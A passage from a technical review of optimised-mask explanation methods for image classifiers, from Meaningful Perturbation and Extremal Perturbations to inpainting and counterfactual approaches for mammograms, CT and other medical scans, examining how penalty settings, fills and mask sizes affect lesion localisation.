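The method that Fong and Vedaldi published in 2017 goes by the name Meaningful Perturbation. Write *x*_m for the image after mask *m* has altered it, where a mask value of 1 keeps a pixel and 0 replaces it completely. The deletion form looks for the mask that minimises

*f*(*x*_m) + *λ* Σ (1 − *m*(*u*)).

The first term is the score that remains. The second adds up how much of the image the mask deletes and multiplies it by a weight, *λ*. The preservation form minimises

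*λ* Σ *m*(*u*) − *f*(*x*_m),

so it rewards a high score and charges for every pixel kept.

Nobody can try every mask. Even if each cell of a 28 by 28 grid could only be on or off, there would be 2^784 of them. Fong and Vedaldi use gradient descent instead, with these standard settings for a 224-pixel image:

1. Set up a mask of 28 by 28 cells, each covering 8 by 8 pixels. Start from the smallest circle in the centre that, when blurred, suppresses the score by 99% as much as blurring the whole image.
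2. Enlarge the mask to the size of the image and smooth it with a Gaussian blur of 5 pixels.
3. Shift the mask by a random 0 to 3 pixels, which they call jitter, and blur the image wherever the mask is low.
4. Run the classifier and calculate how a small change in each cell would affect the total of the score and the penalties.
5. Change every cell slightly in the direction that lowers the total.
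6. Repeat for 300 steps.

The total includes a second penalty, called total variation, which discourages ragged masks:

*λ*₂ Σ |∇*m*(*u*)|^*β*.

Here ∇*m*(*u*) is the difference between neighbouring cells. The standard values are 0.0001 for the area weight, 0.01 for *λ*₂ and 3 for *β*.

Starting from a circle probably helps with redundant evidence. If either of two pockets of fluid is enough to keep the score at 0.9, slightly fading one doesn't change the score, so a search that starts from the intact image has no gradient to follow. With the circle, the search starts after the score has already fallen sharply, so it only has to shrink the mask.

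### Adversarial masks

A search with no limits on the mask tends to find patterns that confuse the network. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017) shows a mask that changes a photo of a tabby cat almost invisibly, yet stops the classifier from recognising the cat. Fong and Vedaldi's search left the pole alone in a photo of a maypole and put sharp-edged marks in the sky. That search used a constant fill and the standard values for both penalty weights, so the weights alone don't prevent the problem. Blur is safer than a constant or noise fill because it creates fewer sharp contrasts.

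A rough calculation shows why the search tends to produce these patterns. Suppose 2,500 pixels of tissue contain no evidence, and replacing any one of them changes the score by a small random amount with an average of zero and a standard deviation of *s*. Covering all of them typically changes the score by √2,500 × *s*, or 50*s*, because most of the effects cancel. A search that can set each pixel separately will cover only the half that lower the score, which reduces it by about 1,000*s*. The speckled mask therefore has 20 times the effect while covering half the area. Pixels in a real network don't act independently, but speckling healthy tissue may still lower the score more than covering a small lesion.

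The coarse grid reduces this advantage. With cells of 8 by 8 pixels, the effects of 64 pixels partly cancel before the search can choose among them, and the reduction falls from 1,000*s* to about 125*s*. The total variation penalty discourages speckle, and jitter disrupts patterns that depend on exact pixel positions. Dabkowski and Gal also vary the fill at random between a blurred copy of the image and a noisy plain colour, so a pattern has to be effective with both.

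*Extremal Contours* (Karimzadeh, Alonso and colleagues, 2026) takes a stricter approach by limiting the mask's shape. It replaces the grid with a single closed outline, described by a short series of waves around a central point. This leaves little room for adversarial patterns and guarantees one connected region. But if a patient has a lesion in each lung, the region can't cover both without also covering tissue between them.

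Users can test a finished mask for this fault by simplifying it or changing the fill. If the score on a scan then recovers, the original mask was probably adversarial. Fong and Vedaldi blurred their masks, converted them to on-off regions and applied them to 5,000 photographs with constant, noise and blur fills. The scores still fell quickly as the regions grew.

### How the penalty weights decide the size of the region

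In the deletion form, the region grows as long as each extra cell lowers the score by more than *λ*. Suppose that deleting the most important *a* cells reduces a probability of 0.9 to 0.9 × e^(−*a*/10), so that each further cell matters less. Ignoring the smoothness penalty, the region stops growing at

*a* = 10 ln(0.09/*λ*).

The region covers 68 cells with the standard weight of 0.0001, 45 with a weight of 0.001 and 22 with 0.01. The classifier and the scan are the same each time, so a user can infer little about the size of the lesion from the size of the region without an independent reason for choosing the weight.

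The right weight also depends on whether the model's output is measured in probabilities or log-odds, and on how many cells the mask has. Log-odds cover a much wider range than probabilities, so switching to them has a similar effect to lowering *λ*. Doubling the number of cells per side puts four cells over the tissue that one covered before, so the same weight counts four times as much. This helps explain Rahman and colleagues' warning that the method is highly sensitive to its settings.

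For small lesions, the smoothness penalty matters more than the area penalty. Deleting a single cell completely and leaving its neighbours untouched adds 0.0001 to the area penalty but about 0.04 to the total variation penalty, because the mask jumps from 1 to 0 on all four sides. The formula cubes the differences, so a gradual slope adds much less than a sudden step. A cone-shaped hole that fades out over four cells in every direction adds only about 0.01 in total, but it is 64 pixels wide at its base. The published settings therefore favour a wide, soft hole even when the lesion fits in one cell.

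Fong and Vedaldi found that their method did not produce clear heatmaps when objects were very small, and they blamed the two penalties. On about 20,000 everyday photographs, its hit rate was 37.5%, compared with 44.5% for an ordinary sliding patch and 27.9% for always choosing the centre of the image. That test used ten times the standard area weight, so the standard settings might have done better or worse. The method beat the sliding patch at drawing boxes around the main object, with an error rate of 43% to 44% compared with 49% to 51%. Optimisation seems to have helped more with outlining large objects than with finding small ones.

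### Extremal Perturbations

Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, object that a mask's score, area and smoothness have no common unit, so the meaning of a particular trade-off between them is unclear. Their method, Extremal Perturbations, fixes the area in advance and searches for the highest-scoring smooth mask that keeps a share *a* of the image.

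To enforce the area, the method sorts the mask values from lowest to highest and compares them with an equally long list of zeros followed by ones, where the share of ones is *a*. The penalty is the sum of the squared differences. For an image of ten pixels and an area of 20%, the target is eight zeros followed by two ones. A mask that fully keeps two pixels and removes the rest has a penalty of 0. A mask that keeps every pixel at 20% strength has the same total, but its penalty is 8 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8² = 1.6. The penalty therefore controls the mask's size and pushes each value towards 0 or 1.

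Fong and colleagues keep the mask smooth with max-convolution, which places a soft-edged disc on every cell, scales it by the cell's value and gives each pixel the highest value of any disc that reaches it. The mask can't change faster than the edge of a disc, and a fully switched-on cell keeps its value of 1 at the centre. Ordinary smoothing would lower that peak and spread a single switched-on cell into a faint grey smudge. In practice, they use a smoothed maximum, because a strict maximum would pass information back to only one cell per pixel.

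In the last stage, Fong and colleagues repeat the search for areas of 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and report the smallest area whose score is at least as high as that of the intact image. They call the mask of that size extremal because, by definition, no smaller mask would do as well. This is true only if the search has found the best mask of every size, which gradient descent can't guarantee. The result is also coarse because the tested areas are far apart. If the classifier needs 11% of the scan, for example, the reported area is 20%.

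The sweep also shows what the classifier gains as more of the image becomes visible. In a photo of a banjo, the 5% mask kept the fretboard, and larger masks added the rest. In 98.45% of the photographs tested, the score never fell as the area grew towards the smallest sufficient size, which suggests the searches were reasonably consistent with each other.

Fixing the mask's area improved the hit rate considerably. On a large collection of everyday photographs, Extremal Perturbations scored 56.5% with one network, compared with 54.7% for RISE and 57.3% for Grad-CAM. An on-off mask has no highest point, so Fong and colleagues added up the masks for four areas and blurred the sum by 9% of the image's shorter side, or about 20 pixels on a 224-pixel image. Part of the result therefore comes from this extra step.

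### Which settings remain

Fong and colleagues write that their changes "remove all tunable hyper-parameters from the optimization problem". Cooper and colleagues disagree. They say users still have to choose the learning rate, number of iterations, mask enlargement, blur and jitter, and that these settings may not suit a new model or dataset. The method's public code, Facebook's *Source code for torchray.attribution.extremal_perturbation*, supports their objection. The table compares its defaults with those of Meaningful Perturbation.

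| Setting | Meaningful Perturbation | Extremal Perturbations, public code |
|---|---|---|
| Usual form | Deletion | Preservation |
| Size of region | Set indirectly by a weight of 0.0001 | 10% of the mask |
| Smoothness | Total variation weight of 0.01 | Disc setting of 21 pixels |
| Cell width | 8 pixels | 7 pixels |
| Strongest blur | 10 pixels | 20 pixels |
| Steps | 300 | 800 (1,600 in the paper) |
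| Learning rate | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Jitter | Shifts of 0 to 3 pixels | Mirror image at every second step |

The claim holds for the weight that trades area against score. The area penalty still has a weight, but once it is large enough to enforce the chosen area, its exact value should make little difference. The learning rate and the number of steps affect how close the search gets to the best mask, and a user can check them by running the search for longer. A longer search doesn't test the choice of blur or disc width, because the blur determines what counts as removed and the disc width determines which masks are possible.

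The jitter is a particular problem for medical images. A mirrored photo of a dog still looks like a dog, but a mirrored chest X-ray puts the heart on the wrong side and reverses the laterality marker. Half of the steps would optimise the mask for anatomy that was rare or absent in the classifier's training data. The code lets users turn the jitter off, which is the better choice for chest X-rays.

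In *What Pixels Are Enough?*, Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) also optimise the area, starting from 25% of the image. They minimise the squared difference between the original output and the output for the masked image, plus twice the area as a fraction of the image. This brings back the kind of trade-off that fixing the area was meant to avoid. If the output is a probability, letting it fall from 0.9 to 0.8 adds 0.01 to this total, the same as keeping another 0.5% of the image, or about 250 pixels at 224 by 224. Keeping a lesion of 10 by 10 pixels adds 0.004, so the search drops it if it accounts for less than about 0.06 of the probability. Trędowicz and colleagues used the same weight on area for everyday photographs and for retinal images of premature infants, although there is no obvious reason why one value should suit both.

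Their fill mixes a blurred copy of the image with a warped and recoloured copy, so that the search relies less on texture and colour that survive blurring. If a scan shows disease, the warped copy shows it too, so a faint second lesion may appear in the area the mask is meant to remove.

### Masks too large for small lesions

A fixed mask area is a problem when the lesion is much smaller than the smallest area in the sweep. In a 224 by 224 pixel image, a 5% mask covers about 2,509 pixels, or about 25 times the area of a 10 by 10 lesion. For their hit-rate tests, Fong and colleagues went as low as 2.5% on one collection of photographs and 1.8% on another with smaller objects. The table shows the best IoU that a mask of each size could reach on the 10 by 10 lesion by covering it completely.

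| Area kept | Pixels | Multiple of the lesion's area | Best possible IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5,018 | 50 | 0.02 |
| 5% | 2,509 | 25 | 0.04 |
| 2.5% | 1,254 | 12.5 | 0.08 |
| 1.8% | 903 | 9 | 0.11 |
| 0.2% | 100 | 1 | 1.00 |

On an X-ray that shows 40 cm of the body from side to side, a square mask with 5% of the image's area is 9 cm wide. It can contain the whole of a 1.8 cm wide lesion in 41 × 41, or 1,681, different positions. If the classifier uses only the lesion, all of these positions score the same, much as a large patch produces a flat top in an occlusion map. Small artefact responses or the starting point of the search then determine where the mask ends up. Using a larger version of the image doesn't help, because the mask's area is a percentage of the image's area and the lesion grows along with the image.

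Choosing a smaller percentage isn't enough either. With the public code's default disc setting, one switched-on cell produces a spot about 46 pixels wide at half its peak value. That spot covers about 1,640 pixels, or 3.3% of the image, so the smoothing prevents masks as small as 1.8% or 0.2%. The code also calculates the percentage on a 260 by 260 pixel canvas that extends beyond the edges of the image. A setting of 5% can therefore mark up to 3,380 pixels inside the image.

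To get a spot 10 pixels wide, the user would have to reduce the disc setting from 21 to about 5 pixels and use smaller cells. Smaller cells make adversarial patterns easier to find. By the earlier estimate, shrinking the cells from 7 pixels to 2 makes such patterns about 3.5 times as effective. Small masks therefore need more careful testing, with several fills.

Cooper and colleagues give an example of this in a photograph containing a small fork. RISE and Extremal Perturbations failed to mark the fork, while their own hierarchical method and Grad-CAM found it. They suspect that settings governing the size of the region caused both failures. They chose this photo to show how much methods can differ, so it can't be used to estimate how often small objects are missed.

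### Deletion and preservation with several lesions

Deletion and preservation can select different regions when a scan shows more than one lesion. Dabkowski and Gal show this with a photo of several seals. The smallest region that was enough for the classifier contained part of one seal's face, including the whiskers, and kept its confidence above 90%. The smallest region whose removal destroyed the prediction was much larger and covered the evidence for all the seals. *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks* (2021) makes the same point with two dogs, either of which is enough for the label "dog".

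In this example, an image has two lesions, each covering 20 cells of the mask. Either lesion alone would give a probability of 0.9, and both together would give 0.99. The table shows the total that the search minimises for each choice, ignoring smoothness. In each column, the search picks the choice with the lowest total.

| Lesions deleted or kept | Deletion, *λ* = 0.0001 | Deletion, *λ* = 0.01 | Preservation, *λ* = 0.0001 | Preservation, *λ* = 0.01 |
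|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.990 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 0.902 | 1.10 | −0.898 | −0.70 |
| Both | 0.004 | 0.40 | −0.986 | −0.59 |

Deletion selects both lesions at either area weight, because covering only one leaves the score at 0.90. Preservation selects both at the low weight but only one at the high weight, because the second lesion raises the score by just 0.09. If the score is the same with one lesion as with two, preservation keeps only one at any weight above zero, and the map does not show that the other would have done equally well.

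A clinician may see such a map as a mistake. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues describe a study in which radiologists graded Grad-CAM maps from a network that detects bleeding in the brain. The radiologists called a map incorrect if it missed any haemorrhage, although the network needed to find only one to classify the slice correctly. A preservation mask would often fail the same test even though it accurately showed what was enough for the network's classification.

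Photographs commonly contain more than one region that is enough for a confident prediction. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) divides each photograph into 49 squares and searches for small sets of squares that meet this standard. It finds about two sets per photograph if they have no squares in common, and about five if two sets may share one square. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports a search of 5,000 photographs for sets that kept at least 90% of the original confidence. About 30% of the photographs had more than one set, again allowing one shared square. If both counts are right, a minority of photographs probably have a great many sets and raise the average.

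One remedy is to return several masks. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2023) describes a tool that ranks pixels by how much they contribute to the prediction, then uses the ranking to extract several different regions, each sufficient for that prediction. On a scan, a second region that contains only a laterality marker would be a useful warning, and a search for a single mask could easily miss it.

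Another remedy is to combine the two forms. Dabkowski and Gal reward a mask if the classifier recognises the object inside it and fails to recognise it in the rest of the image. Fong and colleagues similarly offer the option of maximising the score inside the mask minus the score outside it. In the example with two lesions, keeping one gives 0.90 − 0.90 = 0 and keeping both gives 0.99 − 0 = 0.99, so the combined form selects both. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) formally defines this kind of region as a complete explanation, which is a set of pixels that is both sufficient and necessary for the prediction, with no smaller set inside it that is also both.

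The sweep in Extremal Perturbations offers a partial solution too. As the permitted area grows, the mask has room for a second lesion and will usually include it if that raises the score. Fong and colleagues saw this in photographs of several impala. Someone trying to find every lesion is therefore better off checking all the masks in the sweep, since the smallest sufficient one may leave some out.

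Deletion or the combined form usually works better for locating several lesions. Deletion also leaves most of the scan intact, while a preservation mask that keeps 5% of the scan blurs the other 95%, which risks larger artefact responses. Versions built for medical images reduce this risk by filling with synthetic healthy tissue instead of blurring. Deletion doesn't guarantee a complete outline, though, because the search may need to cover only the middle of each lesion.

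### Searching faster or without gradients

These searches are slow. Extremal Perturbations, the optimised-mask method in Cooper and colleagues' timings, took 53 seconds per photograph. Dabkowski and Gal instead trained a second network on 250,000 photographs to predict the mask directly, and it processes more than a hundred images per second. At first, the network masked the main object regardless of the class it was given, so they gave it a false class 30% of the time and penalised any mask it produced in those cases.

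Cooper and colleagues argue that a predicted mask is disconnected from the classifier it is meant to explain. This seems to be a real risk for medical images, since a mask-predicting network trained on chest X-rays could learn where pneumonia usually appears and mark that area even when the classifier based its diagnosis on a laterality marker. A user can at least check each predicted mask by applying it to the image and running the classifier once on the result.

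Other methods search by trial and error, which needs only the classifier's outputs. A greedy search divides the image into regions and adds the one that raises the score most, then the next, and so on. It can miss two regions that matter only in combination, because neither looks useful alone. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* introduces a method called TRACE that judges whole sets of regions together:

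1. Divide the image into 64 regions and choose how many to keep.
2. Draw many masks that each keep exactly that number, giving every region the same chance at first.
3. Run the classifier on each masked image and pick out the masks with the highest scores.
4. Raise the chances of the regions that appear most often in those masks.
5. Repeat for a fixed number of rounds and return the best mask found.

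There are 7.6 million ways to keep 5 of 64 regions, so TRACE tests only a small fraction of them and may miss the best one. Its result is still a good starting point for a greedy search. On photographs that a standard network classified correctly, starting from TRACE raised the insertion area from 0.841 to 0.848 and reduced the number of runs from about 4,080 to 3,730. The deletion area got worse, rising from 0.130 to 0.142. This trade-off is not surprising, because TRACE rewards only preservation by default.

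The researchers also compared TRACE with iGOS++, a gradient-based mask search, on 270 wrong answers that a vision-language model gave about photographs. Showing the model only the regions that TRACE selected corrected 94% of the answers, compared with 73% for iGOS++. TRACE searches directly for regions that produce the desired answer, so the test suits it.

For a scan with several lesions, the user would need to switch TRACE to its combined score, which also rewards masks whose removal destroys the prediction and takes twice as many runs. The user must still choose how many regions to keep, and the result varies slightly between runs. The regions are also large. With 64 of them on a 224-by-224-pixel image, each covers 784 pixels on average, almost eight times the area of a 10-by-10-pixel lesion.

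## Optimised masks built for medical images

Fong and Vedaldi designed their mask search for use on photographs and usually remove evidence by blurring it, which can leave a large mass on a mammogram almost intact. Major and colleagues keep the search but fill the masked region with synthetic healthy tissue. They look for the smallest region whose replacement lowers the classifier's disease score.

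### What the search minimises

Write *p* for the classifier's probability of a mass on the original mammogram and *z* for its log-odds, and write *p*′ and *z*′ for the same scores after inpainting. The search minimises

*λ*₁[−ln(1 − *p*′) + (*z*′ − *z*)] + *λ*₂ × roughness + *λ*₃ × size.

- **−ln(1 − *p*′)** is close to zero if the inpainted scan looks healthy to the classifier, and large if it still looks diseased.
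- ***z*′ − *z*** is the change in log-odds, so it becomes more negative as the disease score falls.
- **Roughness** is the total variation of the mask.
- **Size** is the Dice overlap between the masked region and the whole breast. In the researchers' trials, this worked better than the mask's average value.

In the paper, the first two terms use the probability of a class *c*, which stands for disease. As written, the formula would reward a higher disease score, so the version above follows the stated aim instead.

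The researchers used grid search to set *λ*₁ to 1 and the other two weights to 0.1. If the original probability is 0.9, the first two terms add up to 2.3 before any inpainting, −4.3 if inpainting lowers the probability to 0.1, and −6.8 if it lowers it to 0.01. The scan already counts as healthy at 0.1, but going on to 0.01 still reduces the total by 2.5. The size term barely offsets this reduction, because Dice can't exceed 1, so even a mask over the whole breast adds only 0.1. Unless the researchers rescaled the terms, the region probably stays small mainly because of the smoothness penalty. This fits their remark that the masks were especially sensitive to that penalty's weight.

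The search starts from a regular grid of holes, takes 100 steps of gradient descent, and then thresholds the mask at 0.5 to produce a binary region. Major and colleagues call the method model-agnostic, but it needs the classifier's gradients as well as its outputs.

### Filling the hole with partial convolutions

An ordinary convolution multiplies the pixels in a small window by a set of weights and adds up the results. At the edge of a hole, it mixes real tissue with empty pixels. A partial convolution uses only the known pixels and divides by their number. If a 3 by 3 window contains three known pixels with a brightness of 0.6 and six empty ones stored as 0, a plain average gives 0.2, which is too dark, but a partial convolution with equal weights gives 0.6. The network then marks that position as known, so the hole shrinks with each layer.

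Major and colleagues' network has eight of these layers to compress the image and eight to rebuild it. They trained it only on healthy mammograms. From each one, they cut up to 400 holes of 8 by 8 pixels, some of them in clusters, and trained the network to restore what was missing. The training loss compares individual pixels and the overall texture and appearance of the image.

These holes covered at most about 10% of the image, so the network may have had little training on single large holes. Large holes are also harder for newer generators to fill. In *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification*, six radiologists rated 100 mammograms in which a diffusion model had replaced the lesions, and their ratings tended to fall as the replaced area grew.

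### The mammography test

Major and colleagues tested the method on 334 scans with masses and 778 healthy scans. When they checked the inpainting, filling in healthy tissue barely changed the classifier's AUC, but filling in the masses lowered it from 0.89 to 0.83. They take this as evidence that inpainting changes the score only where it should.

The fall to 0.83 is surprisingly small, though. If the classifier relied only on the masses and the inpainting removed them completely, the AUC should drop to about 0.5. The inpainting holes were random, so they may have left parts of the masses in place. The classifier may also have used something other than the masses. The scans with masses came from a curated release of a public mammogram collection, and the healthy ones came from the original release. Any difference in processing between the two would be a signal unrelated to disease, like the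 hospital differences that Zech and colleagues found in chest X-rays.

To test localisation, the researchers compared their masks with a plain gradient map and with CAM, the forerunner of Grad-CAM. Those two maps cover the whole image, so the researchers kept only the top 50%, 25% or 10% of their values. They measured the distance between the centres of the marked region and the annotated mass. They also measured the Hausdorff distance, which is how far the most distant point of either region lies from the other. The images were 576 by 448 pixels.

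| Map | Part of map kept | Distance between centres (pixels) | Hausdorff distance (pixels) | Share of breast marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major and colleagues | Mask cut at 0.5 | 137 | 227 | 2% |
| CAM | Top 50% | 200 | 359 | 43% |
| CAM | Top 25% | 182 | 309 | 24% |
| CAM | Top 10% | 144 | 232 | 10% |
| Gradient map | Top 50% | 164 | 371 | 50% |
| Gradient map | Top 25% | 163 | 350 | 25% |
| Gradient map | Top 10% | 166 | 329 | 10% |
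| Major and colleagues, no smoothness or size terms | Mask cut at 0.5 | 163 | 328 | not reported |

In the last row, without the smoothness and size penalties, the mean distance rises from 137 to 163 pixels and the map becomes scattered and noisy. Both distances are then almost the same as for the gradient map's top 10%, so without the penalties, the realistic fill and the search brought no gain over a simple gradient map in this test. The researchers removed both penalties together, so the test doesn't show which one matters more.

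The advantage over CAM is less clear. CAM's distance falls from 200 to 144 pixels as the cut-off gets stricter, which leaves a gap of only 7 pixels, and its map still marks five times as much of the breast as the optimised masks do. A large region tends to have a large Hausdorff distance even when its centre is in the right place. Keeping the top 2% would have made the areas equal, and CAM might then have matched or beaten the optimised masks.

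None of the maps is precise. If the image covers 24 cm from top to bottom, 137 pixels is about 5.7 cm, which is much wider than many breast masses. In the examples Major and colleagues show, the masks appear around the edges of the masses. They consider this reasonable because the margin distinguishes a mass from normal tissue.

### Predicting the mask in one pass

The search takes 27 seconds per mammogram. To make it faster, the same group trained a network to predict the mask directly, as Dabkowski and Gal had done for photographs. Lenis, Major and colleagues (2020), in *Domain aware medical image classifier interpretation by counterfactual impact analysis*, train it like this:

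1. Pass the scan through the classifier and collect its internal features at four resolutions, from coarse to fine.
2. Weight these features by relevance and combine them into a mask the size of the image.
3. Inpaint the masked region with a partial-convolution network and run the classifier on the result.
4. Adjust the mask network to lower the disease score and keep the mask smooth, with a fixed upper limit on its area.
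5. Repeat over the training set for up to 5,000 rounds, leaving the classifier itself unchanged.

Once the network is trained, mapping a new scan takes only the first two steps. The network produces 75 mammogram maps per second, compared with 50 for Grad-CAM and 31 for a gradient map, and is about 2,000 times as fast as the search. These speeds don't include training, which a user would have to repeat for each new classifier.

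Lenis and colleagues drew boxes around the masses and the marked regions, and counted a mass as found if the two boxes overlapped enough. They give the criterion as an IoU "≤ 0.125", which looks like a misprint for "≥", because otherwise a box that missed the mass completely would count as finding it. Their masks scored 0.45. Grad-CAM scored 0.06, 0.23 and 0.28 at the same three cut-offs as before, and the gradient map scored 0.27, 0.30 and 0.25.

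An IoU of 0.125 is a lenient standard, since two boxes of equal size pass if they share 22% of their area. The method still missed more than half of the masses. The cut-offs also put Grad-CAM at a disadvantage. If a mass fills 1% of the image and the top 10% of the map forms a single blob, the IoU can't exceed 0.10, so Grad-CAM fails even when the blob is centred on the mass.

The two papers' distances aren't comparable either. The mean Hausdorff distance was 227 pixels for the search and 188 for the network, apparently on the same test scans. But the gradient map's distance also fell, from 371 to 241 pixels at the loosest cut-off, so the group must have changed something else between the studies. The AUC with masses inpainted also rose from 0.83 to 0.86, which gives more reason to doubt that the inpainting removes everything the classifier uses.

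#### A limit based on average lesions

Lenis and colleagues suggest setting the area limit at some multiple of the average mass size. If the average mass fills 1% of the image and the limit is 2%, the mask can cover at most two fifths of an unusually large mass that fills 5%. The limit can also be too loose for small masses. The researchers define the ideal mask as the smallest one that works, but their training loss has no term for size, so only the smoothness penalty discourages the network from masking the full area allowed. For small nodules, this leads to the same low IoU as the fixed areas in Extremal Perturbations.

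Calculating the average size also requires expert outlines, which many users of these maps don't have. The group's second dataset, chest X-rays with tuberculosis, had no outlines, so the researchers could report that the masks were small, about 6% of the image, but not whether they were in the right place.

Cooper and colleagues object that predicted masks are disconnected from the classifier, and this applies here too, although Lenis and colleagues' network at least takes the classifier's features as input. Lenis and colleagues also checked that randomising the network's weights turns the maps into noise, but that would happen with almost any trained network. A better check would be to train a second classifier that relies on a known shortcut, such as a marker in the corner, and see whether a mask network trained for that classifier highlights the shortcut.

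### Comparisons with other perturbation methods

Neither study compared its method with occlusion, RISE or Meaningful Perturbation. The researchers reasonably avoided blur and noise fills, which they argue don't suit medical images, but they could have run an occlusion scan with their own inpainting network. That would have shown how much the mask search adds beyond the better fill. They also tuned their own settings for the task but gave CAM and the gradient map three fixed cut-offs. The masks are meant to change the classifier's decision, but neither paper reports how often the finished masks did so.

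*COIN* (Shvetsov, Ariva and colleagues, 2024) compared a trained network with RISE. The network predicts a set of changes, rather than a mask, to add to a CT slice so that the classifier no longer detects a tumour. The map shows where the slice changes most. On slices from patients with kidney tumours, the map had an IoU of 0.432 with the radiologists' outlines, compared with 0.294 for RISE. On artificial blobs placed inside healthy kidneys, it scored 0.646, compared with 0.397 for RISE.

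Shvetsov and colleagues gave each method the cut-off that produced its best IoU, which is fairer than using fixed percentiles. However, they smoothed the maps and kept only the largest connected region for the trained methods alone. The same steps might have improved RISE's results. Keeping only one region would also hide a second tumour.

Their ablation on the artificial blobs supports Major and colleagues' finding about smoothness. Removing the smoothness term lowered the IoU from 0.646 to 0.427, but the classifier's answer still changed on the same 99.7% of slices. A method can therefore change the classifier's answer almost every time and still mark the wrong pixels.

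Switching off the term that involves the classifier had a similar effect, lowering the IoU to 0.424, which is still higher than RISE's 0.397. Much of the localisation therefore seems to come from what the network has learned about normal kidneys and not from the classifier it is meant to explain. *What is Healthy?* (2022) describes a diffusion model that locates lesions without guidance from a separate classifier, by generating a healthy version of the scan and subtracting it. Such a map may find disease well, but it can't show what a particular classifier used.

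*Optimized Global Perturbation Attacks For Brain Tumour ROI Extraction From Binary Classification* (2022) takes the opposite approach. It trains a generator against a tumour classifier instead of the usual second network that judges whether the generator's images look real. The generator learns to change the classifier's output as much as possible while altering the scan as little as possible. This ties the map closely to the classifier, but nothing keeps the altered scan realistic, so the changes could easily be adversarial.

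### Fitting a mask to each scan

Some recent methods go back to optimising a separate mask for every image. *SSplain* (Sunger, Imbiriba and colleagues, 2025) does this for retinopathy of prematurity, an eye disease of premature babies that makes the blood vessels in the retina wide and twisted. The images show only the vessels, on a black background. The mask can keep at most half of the vessel pixels, and the optimisation penalises roughness. Removed vessels turn black, which is a natural fill because black already means no vessel in these images.

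On 100 test images, this method did better on the insertion and deletion tests than nine others, including occlusion, LIME and Extremal Perturbations. Its masks also picked out wider and more twisted vessels, although the search doesn't directly reward this. Part of the advantage comes from confining the mask to vessels, since the other methods could include empty background. To account for this, Sunger and colleagues also compared the methods at equal amounts of visible vessel, and theirs still did better. Limiting the mask to a quarter of the vessel pixels or less made the results worse, so the method may be less suitable when the important feature is one short stretch of vessel.

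*Med-CAM* (Suhail, Anand and Sethi, 2026) trains a small network from scratch on each image, which takes a few seconds. The network learns a small mask that preserves both the classifier's answer and its internal activations, even when random content replaces the background. On skin images, the classifier's average confidence rose from 75% on the original to 93% on the masked version. Because the mask is supposed to reproduce the original output, this rise suggests that it removed evidence against the diagnosis or introduced an artefact, though Suhail and colleagues present the rise as a strength. They also used different penalty weights for skin images and tissue slides, and compared their masks with Grad-CAM's only by eye.

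### Diffusion models that choose where to edit

Major and colleagues search for a mask and use a separate network to fill the masked region, while newer diffusion methods choose the region and generate its content together. *MedDiME* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adds noise to a compressed version of the scan, then removes it in steps, each time nudging the result towards the opposite diagnosis. At every step, it calculates where the classifier's score is most sensitive and allows changes only there. The idea comes from *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), which tested it on faces, street scenes and everyday photographs.

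Working on compressed images makes the method up to 40 times as fast as an earlier diffusion method. But the classifier then needs compressed images as input, so Zeng and colleagues trained a new one. The result explains that new classifier, which may not use the same evidence as one trained on full scans.

The user also sets the size of the editable region in advance, at 20% of the image for skin photographs and 30% for chest X-rays. A further step then widens the region, turning a single compressed cell, which represents 8 by 8 pixels, into a square 40 pixels across. The edit can be smaller than the region, but Zeng and colleagues don't compare it with lesion outlines. Their tests include removing pacemakers from X-rays and rulers from skin photographs, which could help reveal a classifier that relies on such objects.

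Small findings may be a wider problem for generated counterfactuals. *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors* (2025) reports that maps made by editing chest X-rays worked better for enlarged hearts than for smaller findings such as atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. The evidence is a visual impression, with one example of each.

*COGENT* (Rząsa, Zabdyr and colleagues, 2026) represents a lung CT scan as a large set of soft three-dimensional blobs, then adjusts the blobs to raise or lower a network's estimate of future cancer risk. It marks the blobs that change most and compares them with the tumour. However, it can only adjust blobs inside a tumour outline supplied at the start, so the marked region will match the tumour even if the network based its estimate on something elsewhere in the lungs.

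### Counterfactuals without a generator

A trained generator makes it hard to tell whether an edit reflects the classifier or the generator's own habits. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, avoid this by borrowing pixel values from other patients' scans. They also work in the opposite direction from Major and colleagues, starting with a scan that the classifier calls healthy and looking for a small change that makes it call the scan diseased:

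1. For every reference scan that the classifier calls diseased, find a minimal set of pixels that is enough for that answer. A "complete" version of the set must also be necessary for it.
2. Given a new scan that the classifier calls healthy, find the most similar diseased scan and list the brightness values in its pixel set.
3. Place a small rectangle on the new scan, at the position of the pixel set in the diseased one.
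4. Move the pixels in the rectangle step by step towards the listed values, running the classifier each time.
5. If the answer doesn't change before the scan has moved too far from the original, try a larger rectangle.

The researchers tested the method on 560 brain MRI slices and 277 skin images that the classifiers had called negative. With complete pixel sets and a tight limit on the total change to the image, it reversed the answer for 85% of the brain slices and 67% of the skin images. A generative adversarial network and a diffusion model did worse within the same limits. With looser limits, both did better than the method on the skin images, but often by replacing much of the picture. The adversarial network also turned different patients' scans into very similar images, which suggests that it had learned a single change that worked on nearly every image.

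The method is useful for examining missed diagnoses. The classifier had missed a tumour in one of the brain slices, and the edit showed how small a change would have made it predict "tumour". Kelly and colleagues say that the edits need not look like real disease, because the aim is to audit the classifier.

For the same reason, the method is a poor guide to where the disease is. By default, it takes the rectangle's position from another patient's scan, so the position shows where a change would be sufficient, not where this patient has a lesion. A clinician can choose the position instead, but then has to know where to look. The researchers didn't test the positions against expert outlines. The method also still depends on a fill, because the tool that finds the pixel sets covers the rest of the image with a constant value, usually zero. If the black areas affect the classifier's answer,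 the pixel sets and the brightness values taken from them will be wrong.

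## Measuring how much the map changes with the settings

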